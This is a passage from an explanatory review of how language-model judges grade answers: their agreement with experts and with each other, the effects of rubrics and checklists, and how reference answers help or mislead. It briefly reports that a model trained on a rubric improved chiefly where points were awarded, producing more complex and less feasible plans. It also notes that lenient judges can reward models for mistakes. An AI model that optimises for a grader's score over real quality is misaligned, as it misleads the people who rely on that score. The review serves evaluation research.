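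GPT-5 could still tell better plans from worse ones. When asked which of two plans was better overall, it agreed with the expert majority 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, the highest of the three judges. However, its kappas on single criteria were the lowest. Its strictness distorted its scores more than its comparisons, so anyone who reads a score as the share of requirements a plan satisfies would be misled.

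### School mathematics: large errors in the mark

Marking mathematics should leave less room for opinion, and human graders agree closely on it. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. An expert marked each answer with a rubric that awarded points for steps. Four models also marked the answers, using the same kind of rubric and a reference solution, and analysed the steps before giving a mark.

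| Judge | Exact match, students | Off by 2 or more, students | Exact match, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% |

A second person re-marked 50 of the student answers, gave the same mark as the expert on 82% of them, and never differed by two points or more. Expert disagreement therefore can't explain the judges' errors, although 50 answers from one extra grader is a small sample.

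Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini was at least two points off. In 26 of them, Gemini and the expert disagreed on how many points to deduct for an error. Gemini often gave partial credit after a calculation mistake where the expert followed the rubric and deducted the points. Another 20 involved logical gaps that Gemini treated too leniently, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. So these judges were often too generous, while those in the research-plan study were too harsh.

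All four judges did better on solutions that language models had written to the same problems in the style of students. Mao and colleagues suggest that students' mistakes are more varied and less predictable to a model. Tests of judges mostly use model-written answers, so they may overstate how accurately judges would grade people's work.

### From criteria to totals

Matching a total mark exactly is much harder than agreeing on one criterion. Suppose a judge marks ten one-point criteria and gets each right 85% of the time, with independent errors that are as often generous as harsh. It would get all ten right on only 20% of answers. Its errors would cancel on some others, bringing the share of correct totals to about 35%. That share is close to the best result in RealMath-Eval, although 85% agreement per criterion would look respectable in PRBench or HealthBench. On the same assumptions,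 two people would have to agree on about 98% of criteria to match on 82% of totals.

Errors distort a total less when some raise it and others lower it, because they partly cancel. The judge in this example would typically be off by about 1.2 points out of 10, or 12%. With 40 criteria, more of the errors would cancel, and the judge would typically be off by about 2.4 points out of 40, or 6%. Averaging over 1,000 answers would make the error negligible.

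If all the errors were in the answer's favor, the total would be 15% too high on average, however many criteria or answers there were. A judge can also make errors on related criteria together. If it misreads a drug's name, it may misjudge the criteria on dose, side effects and interactions, and these errors won't cancel as independent ones would.

Weights increase the effect of single disagreements on the score. The two physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, but on HealthBench's scale, where a perfect answer gets 1, their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average. The score for a single answer is therefore very uncertain even when physicians grade it.

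### When judges agree with each other

Evaluators often use several judges and treat their agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. Mukherjee and colleagues tested that assumption on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five judges and three people scored 1,182 answers on three general criteria. Graders could objectively check only task quality, which is whether an answer meets the requirements of its task. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two, hallucinations (made-up content) and linguistic acceptability, as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between two graders.

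| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

On the two subjective criteria, judges agree with each other about as much as people do, but they agree with people only 58–66% as much as two people agree with each other. On task quality, the figure is 88%.

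Judges agree with people less than random noise alone would predict. If judges and people were all noisy measures of the same quality, the correlation between a judge and a person would be the geometric mean of the correlations within each group. For linguistic acceptability, that is √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.36, well above the actual 0.21. The judges must have something in common that they don't share with people, perhaps because they learned from similar data. For task quality, the formula gives 0.50 and the actual correlation is 0.42, a smaller gap.

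The gap was wider on a second benchmark, of community health advice. When judges chose the better of two answers, their kappa was 0.45 with each other and 0.13 with people. Goel and colleagues' three judges also agreed more with each other than with experts. Their kappas were 0.37 to 0.42 among themselves, on a larger set of plans, and 0.10 to 0.25 with experts.

Averaging the scores of more judges removes the errors peculiar to each judge but keeps the ones they share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges' averaged scores, and those of a held-out person, with scores from the same two raters. On task quality, the average of two judges agreed with the raters slightly better than the person did. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation with the raters rose from about 0.25 for one judge to 0.38 for five, still below the person's 0.43.

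Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that no number of these judges would match a person on either subjective criterion. A small error in the extrapolation could overturn that conclusion for hallucinations, where the judges' projected limit is a correlation of about 0.43 and the person's correlation is 0.44.

The study has only one objective criterion, and none of its criteria were written for a particular prompt. The gap between judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people varied by language, from 0.23 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu. Still, the study gives evaluators a reason to collect some human verdicts on each kind of criterion, especially the subjective ones, before relying on a panel of judges.

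### Agreement on criteria and the quality of an answer

Even if judges and experts agreed perfectly on every criterion, that would show only that they read the rubric the same way. A physician applying HealthBench's rubrics would also have missed many of the errors that Farrow and colleagues inserted, because no criterion mentioned them.

Researchers therefore check the criteria separately. In PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but agreement between experts on whether an answer met them was only 0.59, measured by kappa. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. Both checks cover only the criteria already on the list, so they can't show whether an important one is missing.

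A model trained to score well on a rubric may improve only in the ways that earn points. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time overall and 77% of the time for meeting the stated requirements. But they preferred it only 44% of the time for clarity and 36% for feasibility, because the plans had become more complicated. The grading guidelines did penalise unnecessary cost and complexity, but Goel and colleagues suspect that the small model used as the judge during training was poor at recognising them. If so, the problem was more in how the judge applied the rubric than in the rubric itself.

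## Does a rubric or checklist beat asking for one overall verdict?

A judge can apply every criterion as an expert would and still give a worse final grade than it would have without them. In a few comparisons, judges graded the same answers with and without criteria, or with different versions of them, and the results were mixed. A rubric helped in a test on student essays, and checklists helped some judges choose between two answers, but other tests found no gain or a loss.

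### The case for splitting up the verdict

A judge that gives one overall verdict can overlook a requirement, especially when a prompt contains several. A checklist makes it consider each one. The separate questions are also easier, since deciding whether an essay mentions ancient Indian history takes less judgment than deciding whether it deserves a 7 or an 8. As with HealthBench, someone who doubts the grade can trace it to the verdict on a particular item.

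A checklist can also make grading worse. It can leave out what matters most or add demands that the user never made, and someone has to decide how much each item counts. Judges can also get easy items wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) describe a HealthBench criterion that counts as met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. They gave their judges this criterion with a made-up answer that contained only follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, then marked the criterion as met.

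Early results favoured checklists. In 2024 Cook and colleagues proposed TICK, in which a language model writes a checklist for each prompt and a judge works through it. According to *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), Cook's team showed that such checklists improve a judge's correlation with human judgments, but did not show when a judge needs one.

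Lin and colleagues removed the checklist from WildBench's WB-Score prompt and compared the resulting model scores with Chatbot Arena's ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.905 without the checklist and 0.925 with it. They report no significance test for this gain of 0.02. They also give 0.940 elsewhere for what seems to be the same correlation with the checklist, and their two figures differ by almost as much as the checklist adds. The comparison covers only the ranking of models, so it can't show whether the checklist made single verdicts more accurate.

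### Checklists for every answer, or only for doubtful ones

Furuhashi and colleagues tested single verdicts on 885 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a set on which human graders agree more than 90% of the time, and on 250 InFoBench answers that three experts had scored from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-4o and seven smaller models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

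- **Basic:** precise yes/no questions about the main requirements, between four and five per prompt on average.
- **Specific:** the same, but with likely correct answers in mind, so that a question can contain the answer ("Does the response state that Mount Everest's height is 8,849m?").
- **Short:** half as many questions as the basic list.
- **Long:** one and a half times as many.
- **Self-revised:** GPT-4o rated its own basic list, wrote feedback on it and then rewrote it.
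- **TICK:** the prompt from Cook and colleagues, without its examples, which they had not published.

Every judge graded each item ten times. When the item was a pair, the judge saw it five times in each order. With a checklist, the judge answered yes, no or not applicable to each question and then gave an overall verdict, which was not just a count of the yeses. Without a checklist, it wrote its reasons and then gave a verdict. The comparison therefore measures what a checklist adds to a judge that already writes a short critique.

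Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a checklist helps only when the judge is unsure. They collected ten verdicts without a checklist and added one only if the verdicts varied enough. With a threshold of three, a 7–3 split between two answers triggers the checklist and a 9–1 split doesn't. When the judge gave scores instead of choosing between answers, they measured the variation by the standard deviation of the ten scores.

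| Judge | Checklist types for which selective use helped significantly on pairs | Least accurate option on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 | Self-revised checklist |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 of 6 | No checklist |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 6 | Short checklist |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3 of 6 | No checklist |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 6 | No checklist |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 6 | No checklist |
| Ministral 8B | 0 of 6 | No checklist |
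| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 6 | No checklist |

Selective use helped significantly in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. Chance would produce two or three such results at the usual 5% level. But all 20 come from four judges, and each judge's six tests use the same no-checklist verdicts for comparison, so the tests aren't independent. The safer conclusion is that selective use helped half of the judges. Size doesn't explain which judges benefited, because Gemma 2 9B did and the larger Gemma 2 27B did not.

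Of the seven options, having no checklist was the least accurate for six of the eight judges. If the options were equally good, each would come last for about one of the eight judges, so checklists probably help judges compare pairs. But the gains were small, at least for the smaller judges, and no way of writing the checklist was best for every judge.

On the 250 scored answers, using checklists selectively didn't help significantly in any of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist. Every judge did best with one checklist and worst with another, but this means little because there were six checklists and only one baseline. The basic checklist was the worst option for four of the eight judges.

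### Marking essays with the tutors' own rubric

The clearest success comes from *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that helps people revise their writing. To check the tool's scores, two English tutors marked 96 short essays that people had revised in the experiment, about half of them with help from a language model. The tutors used a rubric that described levels for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the essays with the same rubric, and a language-model judge without the rubric gave each essay an overall score from 0 to 100.

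Bai and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The judge with the rubric reached 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92), and the one without it reached 0.76 (0.67 to 0.81).

The difference is large, but only one judge received the rubric the tutors had used for marking. The other was not told how much weight to give grammar relative to content. The rubric may therefore have helped mainly by giving the judge the tutors' criteria. Showing a judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score would be needed to separate this effect from the benefit of splitting up the verdict.

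Agreement was lower on 640 essays by learners of English that other experts had already scored, where the judge with the rubric reached only 0.68 on the total score. Bai and colleagues give no figure for a judge without a rubric on those essays, so it is unknown how much the rubric helped.

### Grading sentence by sentence

Graders can also split up a verdict by applying the same criteria to separate parts of an answer. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians grade 300 answers to patients' questions, written by physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Three physicians graded each answer on correctness, relevance and whether it communicates risks. They sometimes rated the answer as a whole and sometimes rated up to six of its sentences, one at a time. Both versions came with detailed instructions, so the experiment doesn't compare grading with and without criteria.

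Physicians agreed more about correctness when they graded individual sentences (kappa of about 0.9) than when they graded whole answers (0.74). Their agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 for whole answers to about 0.3 for sentences, and their agreement about risks was low either way. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a grader can check a factual claim within its own sentence but needs the whole answer to judge relevance or notice a missing warning.

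The gain on correctness may be partly an artefact of the agreement measure, Randolph's kappa. It calculates chance agreement from the number of possible labels alone, so it is high when nearly every item gets the same label. Physicians rated almost every sentence as correct, with averages between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1.

GPT-4o then graded the answers with almost the same instructions. Its agreement with physicians rose on correctness and risks but fell on relevance when it rated sentences on a three-point scale instead of grading whole answers. When the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one yes-or-no verdict per answer, agreement fell on all three criteria.

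The drop on correctness may come from the rule for combining the ratings, which marked a whole answer incorrect if any sentence was rated incorrect. Suppose a judge rates each sentence correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It would then mark about 26% of fully correct six-sentence answers as incorrect, since 0.95⁶ is about 0.74.

### Which text should the judge break up?

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of checking an answer against a reference answer. In each, the judge had to call the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported, and an answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partially supported. The judge did one of the following:

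- listed the answer's claims and checked each against the reference;
- applied a short rubric, which mentioned correctness and completeness, to the answer as a whole;
- listed the reference's claims and checked whether the answer covered each one;
- listed and checked the claims of both.

Each test set had 400 answers. Half were exact copies of the reference, which nearly every judge recognised. The other half were common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and incomplete answers in ASQA and QAMPARI. These are GPT-4.1's results:

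| What the judge did | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens per ASQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% | 475 |
| Graded the whole answer with a rubric | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 410 |
| Split the reference into claims | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% | 526 |
| Split both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% | 701 |

(A token is a word or part of a word, and developers usually pay by the token.)

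When GPT-4.1 split ASQA answers into claims, it scored little better than the 50% a judge would get by calling every answer supported. It recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers. An incomplete answer can contain only true claims, and listing them doesn't show what is missing. When GPT-4.1 split the reference into claims instead, it recognised 87%. Splitting both texts cost the most and did worse on ASQA than splitting the reference alone.

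The other judges showed the same pattern on ASQA, and rewording the prompt didn't remove it. Zhang also ran a smaller test with 50 answers, in which the judges that split the answer were told to consider completeness too. They still scored below the judges that graded the whole answer.

Splitting the answer worked better than the rubric against false claims. On TruthfulQA, it was at least as accurate for all four judges tested with both methods, and significantly more accurate for two. The differences ranged from 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

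### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

If judges apply a criterion differently, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether clearer wording would bring the grades of five judges, all models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, closer to those people gave. They used news summaries (SummEval), chatbot replies (USR) and medical answers from HealthBench's test of judges, all of which people had already graded.

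The procedure needs no human grades. Claude Opus 5.5 split each rubric into smaller criteria, except for HealthBench, whose 34 shared criteria it left unchanged. The judges marked a fifth of the material against each criterion. Opus then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, adding examples from their verdicts where available. As a control, Opus rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. The judges then scored the remaining material with every version.

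On the summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha between judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other criteria gave 0.572, so the choice of criteria mattered. But Kendall's tau with the experts' ratings went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change well within the margin of error (−0.037 to +0.021). On the other two sets, neither agreement between judges nor agreement with experts clearly changed. The HealthBench result is weak evidence, because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the material.

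Opus had no information about how the experts had interpreted an unclear criterion, so its rewrite could lead the judges to agree on an interpretation the experts didn't share. On all three sets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after Opus rewrote the disputed criteria than after it rewrote the others, though chance could explain each difference. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, and a few human grades or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

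They also tested the original rubrics as plain lists of smaller criteria, without rewriting them. Agreement with people stayed the same on the medical answers and chatbot replies, and fell by 0.021 on the summaries, which could be due to chance. Dividing the rubric into items brought no measurable benefit when it gave the judge no new information. This is consistent with the essay rubric having helped mainly by showing the judge what the tutors valued.

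How a rubric is expanded also seems to matter. Han and Kim summarise work by Huynh and colleagues (2026), who found that examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tend to increase judges' agreement with people, while greater complexity tends to reduce it. They also cite ResearchRubrics, a 2025 benchmark for research assistants, on which adding concrete examples helped but having a language model elaborate the criteria hurt.

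### Why some comparisons succeed and others fail

Splitting a verdict into parts works best when the judge can settle each part separately, as with a false claim in one sentence. It works badly for relevance, and it works for completeness only if the judge splits the text that shows what the answer should contain. Checklists also did better when the judge compared two answers than when it scored one, perhaps because comparing only requires finding a difference, while a score also depends on how strict the judge is. But Furuhashi and colleagues tested the two formats on different answers, so the format may not be the cause.

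A model that writes a checklist can turn incidental details into requirements. In one InFoBench task, the user asked which programming language some code was written in. Experts scored an answer 5 out of 5, and Qwen2.5 7B gave it the same score without a checklist. One checklist item was whether the answer recognised the "printf" function as characteristic of C, an explanation the user hadn't requested. When Qwen used the checklist, its score fell below the experts'.

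Furuhashi and colleagues also removed questions one at a time from checklists that had made this judge less accurate. For about 40% of the questions, removal brought the judge's scores closer to people's, though usually only slightly. Yet the researchers found more than 85% of the most harmful questions reasonable, and most of those matched questions people had written for the same tasks. They suspect that the human ratings were inconsistent. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, because removing any question shifts the scores a little, and the researchers picked the largest shifts out of thousands.

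None of these experiments removes a rubric that people wrote for each prompt. An experiment on BiGGen Bench does, and it also tests other aids.

In the essay test, the tutors and the judge with the rubric used the same fixed weights. The checklist judges had to decide how much each question counted. No experiment here changed only the weights, so their effect is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from CQA-Eval, where the rule for combining sentence ratings determined whether agreement on correctness rose or fell.

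The human grades on InFoBench are noisy. The reported correlation between the experts' scores is only 0.35 for the easier tasks and 0.52 for the harder ones. Averaging three experts' scores removes some of this noise. But if each pair of experts correlates at 0.35, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.79 with their average, and any real improvement in a judge would look about a fifth smaller than it is. InFoBench also supplied only 250 answers, compared with 885 pairs from LLMBar. For both reasons, a small benefit on scores could have gone unnoticed.

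**What the human grades mean.** Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine. All nine were incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered good enough. One gave the date the US states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage.

Those nine labels reversed the order of the methods. By the original labels, GPT-4.1 got 56 of the 60 right when it split the reference, 50 when it graded the whole answer and 49 when it split the answer. By Zhang's labels, it got 51, 53 and 54. The differences are small, and the new labels come from one person, who may already have seen the judges' verdicts. Even so, the judge's verdicts were the same under both sets of labels, and only the standard for a complete answer changed.

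## When does a reference answer help, and when does it mislead?

All the judges in Zhang's experiment had a reference answer. A judge grading a mathematics answer without one has to solve the problem itself, or at least check every step. If the prompt includes a correct solution, the judge only has to decide whether the answer agrees with it, which is usually easier.

A reference answer helps when it is correct and good answers resemble it. If the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it fails correct answers. If a question has several good answers, the judge has to decide whether a difference from the reference is a mistake, which requires knowledge of the subject. For example, a reference answer about the seasons might mention the tilt of the Earth's axis, while the answer being graded says instead that the Sun climbs higher in summer and the days are longer. That is true, but the judge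 can't confirm it from the reference.

### Ten mathematics questions

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of reference answers after noticing that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. They gave it ten math questions, each with answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and showed each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

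With the default prompt, GPT-4 failed in 14 of the 20 cases. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6. It failed in 3 when it first solved the problem in a separate call and the researchers put that solution into the judge's prompt as a reference.

GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, so the reference can't have added knowledge that GPT-4 lacked. But it wrote the reference in a separate call that didn't include the answers being graded, so it had no wrong answer to copy. In the first two versions, the prompt included those answers, and Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, when told to solve the problem first, often made exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading.

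With only ten questions, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance, although the drop from 14 to 3 is less likely to be. But the method can only help with problems the judge can solve. If a judge can solve 80% of the problems in a set, its references for the other 20% are wrong. If it relies on them, it will mark correct answers wrong and pass any answer that contains the same mistake.

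### Questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied how well judges recognise correct answers, including answers to questions the judges themselves get wrong. Some of the questions come from BFF-Bench, a new finance set. One asks for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting a company's stake in another. People labelled the models' answers as correct or not.

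According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the work, the data cover 1,200 answers, and judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. High-quality references written by people brought the judges' verdicts much closer to the human labels. The summary gives no figures for either effect, but we would expect both if a reference works by supplying knowledge the judge lacks. An expert's answer is most useful on questions the judge gets wrong, where the judge's own answer is no use as a reference.

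A judge's average accuracy can hide this weakness. Take a judge that can answer 80% of the questions in a benchmark and grades those with 95% accuracy, but grades the rest with only 55% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 87%, which looks acceptable. Yet on the hardest questions, which may be the ones that separate the best models, it does little better than a coin toss. (The figures are invented.)

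### Comparing an answer with a reference

A judge can make mistakes even when comparing a solution with a correct reference. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *VerifyBench*. They collected reasoning problems with known answers from 41 sources and had 22 models solve them. At least two people checked each solution in the benchmark, which has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The judge sees the question, the reference and one solution, so guessing would score 50%.

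VerifyBench-Hard is a second set of 1,000 solutions on which five strong judges split three to two. People found 709 of them wrong, so a judge that rejected every solution would score 70.9%.

| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 25.6% |
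| A program that compares mathematical expressions | 67.0% | 76.0% |

On ordinary cases, the best judges are right about 19 times in 20. Small models are much less accurate, so a reference answer doesn't make up for a judge's inability to compare two answers reliably. On the hard cases, GPT-4o is barely more accurate than a judge that rejects everything. The hard set contains more wrong solutions than correct ones, which Yan and colleagues attribute to larger models' tendency to accept incorrect answers. When developers use such judges to train reasoning models, accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

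Grading accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. GPT-4o correctly graded 96.8% of multiple-choice answers and 94.8% of numbers, but only 90.2% of algebraic expressions and 90.8% of answers in words. A correct expression can look different from the reference, such as x(x + 1) instead of x² + x. The program did well on numbers (85.6%) but hardly better than chance on words (51.6%).

All of these judges had the reference, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the accuracy comes from it. Other researchers have removed the reference in BiGGen Bench and in exam grading, and have also tested other aids.

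### Telling the judge how to use the reference

A request for a summary or a piece of advice has no single correct answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether a reference still helps a judge choose between two answers to such requests. They used 1,385 pairs of answers from five collections, including LLMBar and MT-Bench. People had picked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker models with 7 to 72 billion parameters acted as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

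Two earlier prompts, from LLMBar and from a benchmark called HREF, include a reference but say little about what to do with it. Shi and colleagues wrote a prompt named RefEval that is more specific. It describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and tells the judge to:

- check the facts in each answer against the reference;
- work out how the reference meets the request, then compare how closely each answer matches it;
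- discourage content that goes beyond the reference.

They also wrote a version without the reference, which otherwise asks for the same things: following the instruction, factual accuracy and brevity.

| Prompt | Without a reference | With GPT-4o's reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% | 1.7 |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% | 2.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% | 5.4 |

Just including a reference raised accuracy by about two points, and explaining how to use it more than doubled the gain. The 5.4-point gain in the bottom row is a better estimate of what the reference adds than the 6.8 points Shi and colleagues headline, which come from comparing RefEval with LLMBar's prompt and so include the effect of other wording changes. The 5.4 figure may still be slightly high, because the scores they list for the individual judges give an average gain of only 4.2 points.

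Weak judges gained the most over the same team's prompt without a reference. Mistral Nemo rose from 63.7% to 73.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 71.8% to 79.4%. Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.3 points, to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5 14B lost 0.9 points, although the paper's text reports a significant improvement for every judge.

The benefit also varied by dataset. It was about seven points on HREF's pairs and on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer has a superficial appeal such as an engaging tone. On MT-Bench, which tests general conversation, rewording the prompt did about as much as adding a reference. HREF's prompt reached 76.5% without a reference, and RefEval reached 76.7% with one.

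Accuracy also improved when the 11 judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, with the higher score counted as the preference. With a reference and RefEval's instructions, it rose from 67.8% to 73.6%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the average rose from 80.0% to 81.7%. The baseline prompt was adapted from LLMBar's, so part of the gain may again come from the prompt's wording rather than the reference.

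The 11 judges also agreed with each other more often when they had references, on 81.4% of pairs instead of 76.6%, though judges given the same reference will share its mistakes.

### Who should write the reference?

Shi and colleagues' data allow a comparison of sources, although most of the differences are small.

The judge can write the reference itself. With LLMBar's prompt, the 11 judges reached 73.3% using their own references and 74.0% using GPT-4o's. The prompt gave so little guidance that it hardly mattered who wrote the reference. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, RefEval scored 87.6%, against 86.8% without a reference.

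This benefit is much smaller than in the MT-Bench mathematics test, where GPT-4 could often solve a problem itself but was misled when it saw a wrong solution. Comparing two summaries may not involve a solution at all, so a reference may not help in the same way.

References written by a weaker model may help a judge very little. On four of the five collections, Llama 3.1 70B as judge reached 83.2% without a reference, 85.6% with GPT-4o's references, 85.0% with Mistral Nemo's and 83.4% with those of Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. Tulu's references added almost nothing for this judge, though they added 2.1 points for the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. Shi and colleagues give the Llama judge's baseline as 80.3% in their text, which would make even Tulu's references look useful. Their tables don't agree on this baseline, and differences of a point or two are too small to rely on.

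A language-processing expert on the team rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial LLMBar pairs. The expert saw the instruction but not the two answers or the human preference. With RefEval, GPT-4o's judging accuracy then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 86.7% to 88.6%. Two open models had similar gains.

The gain of under two points came from replacing the references for only 23 of the 319 pairs. For GPT-4o, it amounts to about five pairs. The researchers had chosen those 23 because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, so new references could hardly make its results worse. The other three judges' results are better evidence, since the choice didn't depend directly on their mistakes. The experiment suggests that even strong judges benefit when a person corrects a flawed reference, but it doesn't show how much they would gain if people wrote all the references.

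### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

A judge can also disregard the reference. To test this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took about 3,450 factual questions from four existing sets and replaced each correct reference with a false one in two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same set, such as a different person's name. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For a question about what Iceland is made of, the plausible swap changed "volcanoes" to "glaciers".

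GPT-4o then wrote one sentence stating the original answer and another stating the swapped one. Thirteen judges graded both sentences, first against the original reference and then against the swapped one. They had to decide whether each sentence agreed with the reference in the prompt, so "Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers" should pass when the reference is "glaciers", and the sentence about volcanoes should fail.

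With the original references, most judges were right on well over 90% of the sentences. The table shows the results after random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Passes the sentence that matches the false reference | Fails the true sentence that contradicts it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.1% | 23.1% | 35.1% |
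| Qwen3 30B | 14.7% | 83.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 74.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, including most sentences that plainly matched the reference. The reasoning version of Qwen3, which works through a problem at length before answering, accepted the matching sentences but also accepted a quarter of the true sentences that it should have rejected.

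Lee and colleagues conclude that all judges are vulnerable and that this is a fundamental limitation, but their own results are more mixed. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost far less than the ordinary one. Size alone didn't help, since Qwen2.5 32B lost more than the 7B version on the set they compared.

Several results suggest that the cause is a conflict between the reference and the judge's own knowledge. Random swaps, which often produced absurd references, harmed grading more than plausible swaps, and references naming famous people harmed it more than those naming obscure people. Judges also followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly than on settled facts.

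Lee and colleagues also tested questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, using the judge's answer as the new reference. Accuracy was almost the same with either reference. They take this as evidence that judges can do the task when nothing contradicts what they know. The result is also encouraging for ordinary use, because the judge followed the original reference about as well as its own answer, even though the two differed. Judges may therefore reject a reference mainly when they are sure it is false, and follow it when they are unsure. Some of the differences were slight, though. In one example, the original answer was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism".

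Lee and colleagues tried different prompts for GPT-4o to fix the problem. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after the references were swapped on SciQ and on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 11.2 | 20.2 |
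| Shown graded examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 49.2 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason first | 40.3 | 66.2 | 8.1 | 17.8 |
| Told to reason first, majority of several runs | 42.7 | 65.4 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

Explicitly instructing the judge to rely on the reference helped in every column, but a large loss remained. Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict helped with plausible swaps but, on these two sets, made results worse with random ones. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer said Bing Russell. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was incorrect and the right answer was Shere Khan, so it marked the answer wrong. Lee and colleagues read 50 examples in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all of them the judge had overruled the reference.

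Benchmark references are more likely to contain outdated facts or annotators' mistakes than errors like naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, and the plausible swaps are closer to these realistic errors. With plausible swaps, most judges lost only a few points on three of the four sets, although many still lost 10 to 20 on SciQ. A judge that overrules a mistaken reference may also be grading the answer correctly according to the facts, though not according to the reference. But the score then mixes two standards without showing which one applied to which answer. Asking the judge to report any conflict with the reference separately might help, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

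### Valid answers that differ from the reference

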